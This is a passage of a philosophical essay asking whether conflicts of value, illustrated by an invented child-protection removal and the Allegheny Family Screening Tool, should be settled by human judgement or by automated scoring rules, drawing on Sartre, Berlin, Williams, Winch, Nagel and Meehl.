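# Human Responsibility and Rule-Based Automated Decisions in Conflicts of Value

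## What it means to decide a value conflict by rule or by judgement

Public offices often have to choose between two things that matter when they cannot have both. A hospital with one liver to transplant may have to choose between the sickest patient and the one likely to live longest with it. In recent decades, offices have handed parts of such decisions to printed tables, scoring formulas and computer models, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether they should. Some hold that a person has to make the choice and answer for it. Others reply that people in the same circumstances are entitled to the same treatment, and that a fixed procedure provides this better than different officials each using their own judgement.

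In an invented case, a six-year-old girl has come to school with bruises twice in one term. Her father drinks and has a temper. Her mother is devoted to her, the girl is attached to both parents, and a grandmother lives two streets away. The child-protection office can take her into care or leave her at home under supervision. Two conscientious officers, Hughes and Price, read the same file and agree on its contents. Hughes would take her into care, while Price would leave her at home and visit three times a week. Neither officer makes the decision, because the office works by rule. A computer gives every referred child a score from 1 to 20, and every child who scores 15 or more goes into care. The girl scores 16, so the office takes her into care.

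The office faces a value conflict, a choice in which serving one value (the girl's safety) means giving up some of another (her life with her family). A choice is tragic if every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. This one seems tragic, since the girl has a claim to protection and a claim to be with her parents. Many value conflicts are not tragic, such as a council's decision to give up parking spaces for a bus lane.

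Safety and family life may also be incommensurable, which means that they share no common unit of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the word to Greek geometry and gives the example of a square. Its diagonal is longer than its side, but the Greeks, who had no irrational numbers, could not state exactly how much longer. Two things without a common unit can therefore still be comparable, though some writers use "incommensurable" only for cases where even a ranking is impossible. David Wiggins separates "common or garden variety" conflicts, where two values have no general rate of exchange, from tragic ones, where the particular case has no true ranking either.

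If the office let Hughes or Price decide, it would be giving them discretion, the authority to decide a case by one's own judgement within limits. Instead, it uses a rule-based automated decision, in which a fixed procedure, written by people or learned from data, maps the described features of a case to an output. A clerk with a printed table could apply the procedure as well as a computer. The result is a uniform output, the same answer for every case with the same recorded features, whoever is affected and wherever it arises. The grandmother two streets away can affect the output only if the database has a field for her.

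### Values, facts and disagreement

A conflict of values is different from a shortage of information, though the two are easily confused in child protection, where information is always short. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the shortage gone. Suppose Hughes and Price knew for certain that the girl would suffer one more minor injury and no worse if she stayed, and that in care she would be safe but lose much of her bond with her mother. They would still have to choose between preventing the injury and preserving the bond. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that ignorance is not what makes the typical hard choice hard.

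Risk scores belong on the factual side. The best-documented real one is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 for reports of suspected abuse and neglect. Its first version used more than a hundred factors per child to forecast, among other things, whether a court would place the child in care within two years of an investigation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), its accuracy on that forecast was 70 percent by a standard measure, which means roughly that, given one child who later went into care and one who did not, the model would score the first child higher seven times in ten. Better data might raise the figure, but even a perfect forecast would not settle how much risk justifies breaking up a family, which is the question the invented office answered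 when it picked 15.

Disagreement between people is different from a value conflict. Hughes could feel the pull of both values without a colleague to argue with, and two officers can disagree without any value conflict because one of them misread a date. They can also disagree about what a single value means, such as whether "safety" covers a child's emotional development or only her body. Thomas Søbirk Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, calls this a conceptual conflict and distinguishes it from conflicts between different values. For example, accuracy conflicts with openness when a sentencing algorithm predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do but its maker will sell it only if its workings stay secret. Agreeing on a definition can end a conceptual conflict, but it doesn't help a judge who wants both accuracy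 and openness.

### Causing, answering, being liable, taking responsibility

Suppose that Hughes had made the decision herself and removed the girl, and the foster placement had gone badly. She would have caused the outcome in the sense that it would not have happened without her. The same is true of the teacher who rang the office, and it would be true of the computer if it had decided under the rule. But someone can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. In Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, a visitor breaks a valuable vase because a running child slams into him. The visitor is part of the cause but is not to blame.

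A person is answerable for a decision when others can properly demand that they give reasons for it. In Duff's example, a driver tells his neighbour that he has hit the neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him yet, but can expect an explanation and could criticise him for walking off with a shrug. If the driver swerved to miss a small boy, he has a justification, but he still did the damage and had to account for it to the owner. Hughes likewise has to answer to the girl's parents for her decision, even if she chose well.

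A person is liable, meaning open to blame or to a legal penalty, when their explanation fails. If the driver had swerved to miss a snail, the neighbour could fairly blame him. On Duff's account, answerability creates a presumption of liability, which a good enough answer defeats.

A person takes responsibility when she accepts a decision as her own, with its costs and the duty to explain or repair. David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* separates acknowledging a responsibility one already has from making oneself responsible where one was not before. This second, stronger act has limits. Enoch says that nobody now can take responsibility for Jefferson's owning slaves, because those events are too far away from us. Philosophers still argue over where the limits fall, and *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (Boll, 2024) lists faultless accidents,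 other people's actions, historical injustices and the results of AI systems among the disputed cases. The director of the invented office could perhaps take responsibility in this way for removals under the rule, though she never opened the girl's file. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody fittingly can.

### The argument for a human decider

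With these terms the argument for giving the file to Hughes or Price, and not to the scoring rule, goes as follows.

1. In some value conflicts the reasons, fully and correctly weighed, leave it open which option to take.
2. Only someone who can answer for the choice and stand by it may settle a conflict that the reasons leave open.
3. A machine can neither answer for a choice nor stand by it.
4. Therefore a machine may not settle a conflict that the reasons leave open.

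In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. His argument relies on options that are "on a par", Chang's term for options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual support for premise 1 is a thought experiment. Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. In the girl's case, suppose Hughes admits that neither care nor home looks better to her. If the two were tied, a slightly nicer foster home, one with a garden, would make care the better option. Few people would think the garden settles the choice. So the options were not tied,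 and weighing them has not settled which to choose. A sceptic can answer that Hughes is bad at judging complicated options and that there is a true ranking she cannot see. The thought experiment cannot rule this out.

According to premise 2, if the reasons do not settle the matter, whatever does settle it comes from the decider, and the girl's parents can fairly ask who that was. The premise draws on the ideas of integrity and moral remainder. Integrity means acting from commitments that one holds as one's own and is prepared to stand by before others. A moral remainder is what is still owed or regretted after a justified choice because the losing claim was real. But the fact that the reasons do not settle the matter may not be enough to support the premise. Chang holds in *Human in the Loop!* that when options cannot be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer indeterminate, picking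 at random is permissible as far as the options themselves go. Her only exception is for options on a par. On her view, then, premise 2 requires the options to be on a par, and someone has to show that they are in child-protection cases.

Premise 3 has to rest on the difference between producing reasons and being the party who owes them, whom the parents can blame if the reasons are bad. It cannot rest on machines being unable to produce reasons, since software can print the factors behind a score and a language model will write a fluent justification for either option.

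The conclusion covers only open conflicts, but many referrals to the invented office are clear cases. The office has to remove a child who is in immediate danger of serious injury, and it should dismiss a malicious report about a happy household. An opponent of the scoring rule therefore also has to claim that nobody can sort the open cases from the clear ones beforehand. Otherwise the office could automate the clear cases and keep officers for the rest.

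### The reply from equal treatment

The reply starts with the families.

5. People whom a public decision affects have a claim to the same treatment as anyone else in the same circumstances.
6. If officers settle open conflicts by their own judgement, two families in the same circumstances can get different decisions, depending on who takes the file.
7. Which officer takes the file is no part of a family's circumstances.
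8. A fixed procedure gives both families the same decision.
9. Therefore the office has a strong reason to settle such conflicts by a fixed procedure.

This argument is consistent with premise 1 and is probably stronger if that premise is true. When the reasons favour one decision, training and appeals can bring Hughes's and Price's decisions closer together. When they do not, the two officers differ because of temperament or conviction, and it is hard to tell a mother that she lost her daughter because of someone's temperament. Raz's example does not show this problem, because the person choosing between law and the clarinet is choosing for himself. Officials also have a practical interest in such differences. Allegheny County required the evaluators of its tool to examine, among other things, unwanted variation between individual decision-makers, which the literature calls noise.

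Premise 8 is the weak point. A fixed procedure treats cases with the same recorded features alike, but families can differ in ways that nobody recorded. Half of Allegheny's call screeners, the staff who take the first report, said they were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that doubts seemed to come from the tool's inability to allow for individual circumstances or expected improvement, for example in a family already getting help. Equal treatment also doesn't justify choosing one rule over another. Removing every child who scores 5 or more would be as uniform as removing every child who scores 15 or more, or leaving every child at home.

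The two sides disagree about premise 2, that an open conflict needs someone to decide the particular case and take responsibility for the decision. A defender of the rule can accept that someone must answer for the decision and say that the people who adopted the rule do.

### Which premise a monist denies

Value monism is the view that there is only one ultimate value, such as well-being, and that everything else worth having matters because it contributes to that value. Value pluralism holds that there are several ultimate values and that none reduces to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) adds that nearly everyone accepts many values in everyday choices, so a monist can talk about safety and family life while believing that both contribute to one ultimate value.

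If so, the girl's case has an answer. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) explains that, for a monist, the option containing more of the one value is better, even if nobody can measure the amounts. The monist thus denies premise 1 and holds that an apparently open conflict is ignorance about quantities or, rarely, an exact tie. But a single value might itself have dimensions that cannot be compared, as Mill's higher and lower pleasures do on some readings. Monism therefore settles every conflict only if any two options can also be compared by how much of the one value they contain.

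Pluralists reply to monists by pointing to regret. Blum's example is a mayor who rightly builds a road through a forest to relieve traffic but still regrets losing the forest. If only one thing has value, as the simplest form of monism holds, it is hard to say what she regrets, since she got more of it. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, went further, holding that conflicts between ultimate values have no rational solution. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function (a single numerical scale of better and worse outcomes) can represent human values completely. Blum objects that legislatures weigh liberty against equality all the time and that their debates would be pointless if no answer were better than another.

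So not every pluralist supports premise 1. Some, including Thomas Nagel, think that a person of practical wisdom can see which option is better without a common standard. This seems a good argument for relying on experienced officers, but it fits poorly with premise 2, because the officer can give no further justification for what she sees and so could not give a good answer to a mother who asked why.

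Monism does not by itself require the scoring rule either. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which states what makes a decision correct, from a decision procedure, which is how people should decide. A monist could accept the arithmetic as her criterion and still prefer Hughes and Price to the computer if they produce better results. The arithmetic may also be impossible to do in practice. Petersen grants that monism is better placed in theory to resolve conflicts between values but denies that this advantage carries over to real decisions.

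### A machine that advises, one that decides, and a rule adopted in advance

Most real child protection systems do less than the invented one. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. The score helps staff decide whether to open an investigation or offer help, while a judge decides on removal. The tool flags some scores as "mandatory", but supervisors can override the flag and often did. Between August 2016 and November 2018, they sent 61 percent of flagged referrals for investigation, and 31 percent of low-scoring ones. The invented threshold would have been drastic in Allegheny County. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of black children and 39 percent of white children scored 15 or higher, while only about 9 percent of investigations of neglect-type reports led to a child's removal within 90 days.

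An officer who receives advice from a tool remains answerable for her decision, and the advice may barely change it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores, attended to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. A mid-range score does not prove that a case involves an open value conflict, but if caseworkers disregard such scores, the tool does little to promote equal treatment in those cases. Advisory tools are nevertheless spreading. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families promises that they will help keep families together when appropriate and quickly place children who need placement. In August, the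 Indiana Department of Child Services announced in *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) that the state was one of ten recipients.

A machine decides when its output takes effect with no further human step. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) describes such a system as depending only on parameters set beforehand. "Human in the loop" arrangements fall between a machine that decides and one that only advises. In them, a person must make, approve or be able to stop the machine's decision.

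The invented office has a machine that decides, but it also has a rule that people adopted in advance. Whoever chose 15 weighed safety against family life for all families at once, with no particular girl in view. Less visible choices also weigh values against each other. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that accepting a system's remaining errors for the sake of efficiency already decides a value conflict. Allegheny put safety first when it set its "mandatory" flag to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse.

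So a defender of the rule can refer the parents to the director who adopted it. She can explain why the line is at 15, and can move it if her reasons turn out to be bad. But she cannot say why this girl had to go, except by citing the 16, because she never considered the grandmother. Whether that answer is enough depends on whether the parents are entitled to reasons for the line or to somebody's judgement about their daughter.

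## 1946–1981: the argument that whoever decides a moral conflict must own the decision

The claim that a person has to settle an open conflict and answer for the result predates scoring software. Moral philosophers developed it in the decades after the Second World War, arguing mainly against utilitarians and followers of Kant. Few of their examples come from public offices. They wrote about a student, a chemist, a botanist and the captain of a warship, so their conclusions may not apply to the staff of the invented child-protection office.

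### A student in occupied France

During the German occupation, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's pupils came to him for advice. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived for her remaining son. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French Forces. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) stresses that staying was sure to help one person, whereas leaving might help a whole nation but might also end in a Spanish camp or at a desk filling in forms.

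Sartre found that none of the guidance available to the student settled the matter, and told him, "You are free, therefore choose". Under Christian doctrine, the student should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but his mother and the men fighting were all his neighbours, and either road might be the harder one. Under Kant's ethics, he should never treat a person merely as a means, but he risked treating the fighters that way if he stayed and his mother that way if he left. The student then proposed to go by the strength of his feelings. Sartre objected that a man can only prove he loves his mother enough to stay with her by staying, so he cannot use that feeling to decide. Even asking for advice was partly a decision, since the student knew what sort of man he was asking.

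Sartre held that people bear the whole responsibility for such choices, and he said much the same of people who act under orders. An order from high command is general, so the officer who receives it has to interpret it, and the lives of ten or twenty men may depend on his interpretation. By this reasoning, a manual that left Hughes anything to interpret would not relieve her of responsibility. The invented office's rule leaves her nothing to interpret, since 16 is more than 15. Sartre would probably have replied that she still chooses to follow it, because he thought that not choosing is also a choice.

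Sartre concluded more from the example than it shows. He tried two very general doctrines on the case, and a more detailed rule might have settled it. The American draft law of 1948, for instance, exempted the sole surviving son of a family that had lost a son or daughter in military service. This settled whether the state would draft him, but he still had to decide whether to volunteer. So a public body can have a sensible rule about a conflict that each citizen also has to settle for himself. Sartre's stronger point is that the student partly makes himself a certain kind of person by choosing. This is close to Ruth Chang's later view that committing oneself to an option can create a reason for it.

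Isaiah Berlin approached the subject through politics in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. He attacked the belief that all good things must fit together in the end, so that a single formula could in principle realise them all. In ordinary life, he said, people face equally ultimate ends and must sacrifice some to pursue others. He thought this was why people value the freedom to choose so highly. In a perfect state where no ends conflicted, nobody would have to agonise over choices, and the freedom to choose would lose its central importance.

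Berlin's argument gives little support to officials who want discretion. He was defending people's freedom to choose their own ends, whereas Hughes would be choosing for a family. In the same lecture, Berlin also argued for firm limits on what anyone in authority may do to others. Someone who shares his worry has as much reason to distrust Hughes's power over the girl's parents as to distrust the computer's.

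### What survives of the losing claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* opens with a case that Socrates considers in Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The conflict is easy to resolve, since the man obviously should not return the weapon yet. But his obligation to return it remains, because the weapon still belongs to his friend, who should presumably get it back when he recovers.

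Bernard Williams based a general account of moral conflict on this kind of leftover. His *Ethical Consistency* (1965) compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires.

Suppose Hughes believes that the girl's father was at work all Tuesday, but also believes a neighbour who says he was at home that afternoon. She checks his time sheet and decides that the neighbour got the day wrong. She then stops believing the neighbour, because deciding that a belief is false means no longer holding it, and she has no reason to regret giving it up.

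Desires are different. If Hughes wants to hear a concert and see her sister on the same evening, and she goes to the concert, she can still want to see her sister, since nothing has shown that desire to be a mistake. She may be sorry to have missed her, and she may visit her the following week.

Williams held that a moral claim that loses in a conflict is more like a defeated desire than a rejected belief. If Hughes takes the girl into care for her safety, the girl's claim to live with her mother survives as a moral remainder, which may take the form of regret or a duty to make amends. Williams insisted that a person can feel this regret while being sure that no better option existed. He complained that many ethical theories cannot make sense of this, because on those theories the losing "ought" no longer applies once the conflict is resolved.

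The parallel with desire is imperfect. Nobody would blame Hughes if she stopped wanting to see her sister, but it would be wrong for her to stop caring about the girl's claim to her mother merely because it troubles her.

Regret alone is also weak evidence. People feel bad about accidents they could not have prevented, and those raised strictly may feel guilty about dancing. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The duty to make amends is probably the best candidate for that step. After taking the girl, the office owes her regular visits from her mother and a serious attempt to get her home, and it owes the parents an explanation. These duties are easier to explain if the claim to family life still held after the decision. But a monist can still account for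 them by saying that contact with her mother does the girl good.

Even if Williams is right, an institution can perform most of these duties. The invented office could automatically schedule visits for every child who scores 15 or more. Only a person can feel the regret, and it burdens whoever feels it, so John Danaher later counted relief from such burdens as one reason to give some tragic choices to machines.

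### Whether conflicting duties are a contradiction

One objection to Williams comes from logic. If "ought" implies "can", nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so it may seem that two duties can never really conflict. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses one of Williams's own examples to set out the problem. In Greek legend, a goddess holds up Agamemnon's expedition against Troy, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter to appease the goddess.

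- (a) Agamemnon ought to further the expedition.
- (b) He ought to refrain from killing his daughter.
- (c) He cannot do both.
- (d) If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he ought to do both. So, from (a) and (b), Agamemnon ought to do both.
- (e) If someone ought to do something, he can do it. So, from (c), it is not the case that Agamemnon ought to do both.

The conclusions of (d) and (e) contradict each other. One could avoid this contradiction by denying (a) or (b), which means denying that the conflict was real, or by denying that "ought" implies "can". Williams instead rejected the principle in (d), which logicians call agglomeration. He said that Agamemnon thinks he ought to do each thing but does not think he ought to do both. "Can" works the same way, since Agamemnon can do either one but not both.

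Beirlaen agrees with Williams about the conflict but thinks agglomeration should not be dropped altogether, because people need it for ordinary reasoning. In an example he takes from the logician John Horty, a man called Smith is required by his country either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight, so plainly he ought to perform the alternative service. Deriving this conclusion requires agglomeration, which combines the two duties into a single duty to "fight or serve, and not fight", and that entails a duty to serve. Beirlaen therefore proposes to combine two duties only when it is possible to fulfil both. This rule combines Smith's duties but keeps Agamemnon's separate, because Agamemnon cannot fulfil both of his.

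This repair seems to meet the objection. It shows that someone can believe in real moral conflicts without contradicting himself, but not that such conflicts exist. A follower of Kant can still say that Agamemnon had only one genuine obligation and that the other merely looked like one. Williams later included this view in what he called "the morality system". He found the main statement of this outlook in Kant, but thought that nearly everyone partly shares it. According to Thomas (2024), in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, one of the system's nine commitments is that obligations cannot ultimately conflict.

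### Captain Vere and the demand that a judgement hold for anyone

Melville's *Billy Budd* (1924), a short novel published long after his death, is set on a British warship in 1797, soon after mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms falsely accuses Billy, a popular young sailor, of plotting a mutiny. Billy has a stammer and, unable to answer, hits his accuser, who falls dead. Captain Vere is convinced that Billy did not mean to kill him, but the penalty for the blow is death, and when the officers of the court hesitate, Vere persuades them to convict. He tells them that martial law would be acting through them, and that they are responsible for applying it but not for its harshness. Billy is hanged at dawn. Vere later dies of a battle wound, murmuring Billy's name, and the narrator adds that it did not sound like remorse.

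Peter Winch discussed the case in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965). He put himself in Vere's place and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy, because he would have found it morally impossible, not because he would have lacked the nerve. Yet he refused to say that Vere had acted wrongly. According to Thomas (1997) in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Winch thought that in a sense Vere acted rightly for someone who saw the situation from his involved position. Winch thought that deciding in such a case was partly a way of learning about oneself, namely what one can and cannot do.

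Winch was arguing against a principle that many moral philosophers treated as beyond dispute. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had held that if an action is right for me, it is right for anyone whose nature and circumstances do not differ from mine in important respects. R. M. Hare, who taught Williams at Oxford, went further and derived the principle from the meaning of "ought". He called his version universalizability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), it requires someone who makes a moral prescription about one agent, such as himself, to be equally willing to make it about any other agent in a similar position. On Hare's account, a captain who says "I ought to convict" but will not say the same of another captain in the same position has not made a moral judgement. Winch claimed that some judgements of the form "this is what I ought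 to do" are exceptions because they do not logically commit anyone else in a similar situation, as an essay in The Montreal Review explains.

Sartre is closer to Hare here. He thought that no existing rule could settle what the student should do, but he also thought that a person who chooses is like a legislator deciding for all mankind.

Sidgwick's wording suggests an easy reply to Winch. Because it mentions the agent's "nature", one can treat Vere's character as part of the situation and say that anyone with that character, in that position, ought to convict. Winch has a different character, so his different answer is no exception. This kind of reply is often legitimate. If two people see a child drowning and only one of them can swim, only the swimmer ought to jump in, and so ought any other swimmer in the same position.

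But people can check beforehand whether someone can swim, and everybody can see why it matters. It is much harder to say which feature of Vere makes it right for him to convict. The feature might be that he would conclude, after honest thought, that he must. The universal judgement is then that anyone who would conclude in this situation that he ought to convict ought to convict. That does not help Vere, who has not yet reached a conclusion, and it could never show that he had reached the wrong one. The feature might instead be something more definite, such as a lifelong devotion to naval discipline. But a fanatic can be just as devoted, so someone has to explain why that devotion makes it right to hang an innocent man. Describing the agent as part of the situation therefore either saves the principle by making it empty or leaves this explanation still to be given.

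This does not prove Winch right, since Vere may have been wrong. Thomas points out that Winch left it unclear whether he and Vere were judging by the same values. If Winch cared less about naval discipline than Vere did, they had an ordinary moral disagreement, in which one side can be mistaken. In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Lilian Alweiss argues that people face dilemmas only where moral theory fails to provide an answer, and that Winch's examples do not make universalizability idle. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006), by contrast, maintains that nobody has refuted Winch. People can side with Winch without being sceptics about morality in general. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) says that recent challenges to treating like cases alike target the specific claim that what is good or bad for one agent must be so for any other in a similar situation.

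Alweiss also takes Vere to face a clash between a moral duty and a political one, a reading that Lynette Reid disputes in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019). The point matters for public offices because Vere judges Billy as an officer, and Billy hangs under Captain Vere but would live under Captain Winch. Even if each captain would have done what was right for that captain, Billy could complain that his life depended on a stranger's moral character, and Winch does not answer that complaint. Winch gives the best available reason to think that Hughes and Price could both be right, which makes the argument from equal treatment more pressing.

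Universalizability, however, only partly supports the scoring rule. Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. A universal principle applies to everyone, but it can be as detailed as one likes, and it could mention the grandmother two streets away. Hare's demand doesn't require that the features in the office's database be the ones that count. Both officers can also meet it, since Hughes can be willing to remove every child in exactly this situation, and Price can be willing to leave every such child at home. Hare would say that they cannot both be right, but he would have to go beyond the logic of "ought" to say which of them is.

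### George, Jim and the charge of self-indulgence

Williams returned to the subject in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. The book contains two short stories that philosophers still argue about.

George is a chemist in poor health who cannot find work, and his family is suffering for it. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work much more zealously. In the other story, Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The officer in charge offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one of the villagers himself. If he accepts,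 the other nineteen will go free, and if he declines, all twenty will die.

A utilitarian will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but in both cases he objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious. It does so because it holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so it doesn't matter that the soldiers would be the ones killing the twenty. It adds up everyone's aims, including the soldiers', and if the total goes against George's deepest convictions, he has to set them aside. Williams said that this turns a person into a channel that takes in everyone's projects, including his own, and puts out the best decision. He was describing what a human agent should not become, but the description also fits the computer in the invented office rather well.

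Readers disagree about what the complaint is. Many follow Samuel Scheffler, who took it to be that morality asks too much when it makes people give up what they care about. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, argues that it concerns how a person deliberates. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a moral judgement, and under an impartial theory, he must give it only the weight it would have for anybody. This reading fits the stories better, because Jim can be right to do what the theory recommends and still have good reason to find the choice terrible.

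An obvious objection is that Jim would be self-indulgent to refuse, because he would let twenty people die instead of one to avoid being a killer. Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that a self-indulgent person acts from concern for his own virtue, whereas a man who refuses because he cannot shoot an innocent villager is thinking about the villager. For Williams, integrity is not itself a motive. A person with integrity acts from the motives that are most deeply his own. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it would hardly satisfy the families of the nineteen people Jim could have saved. *The inevitability of inauthenticity* argues separately that if Williams's own scepticism about ethical thought is correct, reflective people will become alienated from their projects anyway, and moral theory is not specially to blame.

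In *Standing for Something* (1995), Cheshire Calhoun argues that integrity is a social virtue. She thought earlier accounts had made it too private by treating it as having a unified self, staying true to one's identity or keeping one's hands clean. On her view, no one can settle alone what is worth doing, so people have to work it out together, and each has only her own judgement to contribute. A person of integrity stands for her best judgement in front of fellow deliberators because she thinks it ought to matter to them. If she hides it to keep the peace, she lets them down as well as herself. Calhoun answers the charge of self-indulgence better than Williams did, because on her account a person of integrity owes her stand to other people.

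It also shows that little of this argument is about who should have the power to decide. The story of George gives a reason not to make Hughes carry out a removal she believes is wrong, but no reason against letting a computer order the removal if the office can find staff willing to carry it out. On Calhoun's account, Hughes can keep her integrity by writing her disagreement into the girl's file and arguing against the rule at staff meetings. The director can have integrity too, if she adopted 15 as her best judgement and is prepared to defend it to the parents. Calhoun's view does rule out an office where nobody will defend the line because each person says that someone else drew it.

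### Nagel on judgement without a general theory

Thomas Nagel defended the decider's judgement without appealing to character. In *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977) he distinguished five kinds of value that can conflict: obligations to particular people or institutions, general rights, utility, the worth of achievements such as scientific discoveries, and commitment to one's own projects. He doubted that anyone would ever place them on a single scale, because they come from different points of view. Someone thinking about utility considers everybody's interests together from outside, while someone thinking about an obligation considers their own relationship to the person they owe.

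Nagel argued that decisions between conflicting values need not be arbitrary. A person can take explicit justification as far as it will go and then rely on judgement, much as Aristotle thought that practical wisdom shows itself more in particular decisions than in stated principles. People also form reasonable beliefs without a general theory of how to decide what to believe. Nagel warned against giving up on systematic ethics because it leaves many problems unsolved, and against getting a definite procedure by ruling out whatever the procedure cannot handle. A database with no field for a grandmother is a fair example of the second mistake.

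It is hard to tell good judgement from confident prejudice. We can check a chess player's judgement against her results, but in an open value conflict there may be no result to check. If Hughes removes the girl, and the girl grows up safe but distant from her mother, Hughes and Price can agree on every fact about the outcome and still disagree about whether the removal was worth it.

Nagel seems to have recognized that public decisions need more than a wise official. He proposed that policymakers work through a standing list of considerations, from procedural fairness to the interests of future generations, with advice on each from people who understand it. The list would make officials consider everything relevant, but because Nagel gave the considerations no weights, two officials could still use it and disagree.

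### Public order and private intuition

Williams wrote *Conflicts of Values* for a volume in Berlin's honour and reprinted it in *Moral Luck* (1981). He separated the claim that values have no common currency from the much stronger claim that nobody can ever resolve a conflict between them rationally, which he did not accept. He also asked why people feel they ought to have a systematic way of resolving conflicts, since he thought reason as such does not require one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied in the preface to *Moral Luck* that any ethical theory could yield a decision procedure for moral reasoning. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* explains this by his view that all reasons for action depend on a person's motivations. Motivations can conflict, so someone can have reasons for each of two incompatible actions, and no theory will remove those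 reasons.

Williams thought that the need for a system comes from public life. A modern state acts on large numbers of strangers through officials they did not choose, and it has to be able to explain its actions to them. They cannot be expected to trust an official's intuition about a case. In private life, a woman who divides her weekends between an ailing father and a small son does not need a formula, and it would be odd to demand that she treat this month like last month. Williams also said that private life has to be partly intuitive to be worth living, because people need to feel more than they can say.

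This concession removes much of the support his earlier work might seem to give discretion. The cases of Agamemnon, George and Jim show what it is like to choose and that a theory can misdescribe that experience, but they do not show that the people affected should have to live with a stranger's intuitions. If Hughes tells the girl's mother that she weighed everything and this seemed right, Hughes may be speaking with complete integrity and still be giving less of an explanation than a public office owes.

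Officials can explain an order that does not produce uniform decisions, though. Judges, for example, have considerable discretion and still give written reasons. An office could list the considerations that its officers must weigh, make them write down how they weighed them, and have another officer review the result. That would meet Williams's requirement even if Hughes and Price sometimes decided differently, so someone who objects to the difference itself needs the separate argument from equal treatment. Some automated procedures also fail the requirement. If the score comes from a model that nobody in the office understands, the director can tell the parents that it was 16 but not why, so she can explain the decision no better than an officer who acted on a hunch.

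Williams made his concession on the condition that public rules stay connected with the private feelings of the people who live under them. Otherwise, the rules will not convince anyone and will flatten those people's experience. In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), he made the related point about politicians that only people who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. This is a better argument for involving people in public decisions than anything in the story of George, because it concerns what happens to those affected. But Williams offered no evidence for this psychological claim, and it does not require the reluctant person to decide each case. A director could be reluctant enough for a whole office if she knew what her rule did to particular families, but she probably won't be if she sees removals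 only as a monthly total.

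## 1954–2005: from prediction formulas to sentencing tables

While Williams and Nagel were defending the judgement of people who face hard choices, psychologists were measuring how good experts' judgement was. They mostly studied predictions, which can be checked against later events, and found that experts usually did no better than a simple formula. In 1987 the United States extended rules beyond prediction by giving federal judges a table for sentencing, although a sentence has to serve aims that often conflict.

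### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert studies the file, often talks to the person, and forms a view. In the statistical method, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula fitted to earlier cases.

Theodore Sarbin had already tried both methods on 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in autumn 1939, in a study that Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grades by entering two numbers into an equation. Counsellors had the same numbers and much more information, including an interview, but their predictions were no more accurate. Meehl collected about twenty such comparisons, on matters such as recovery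 from psychosis and behaviour on parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

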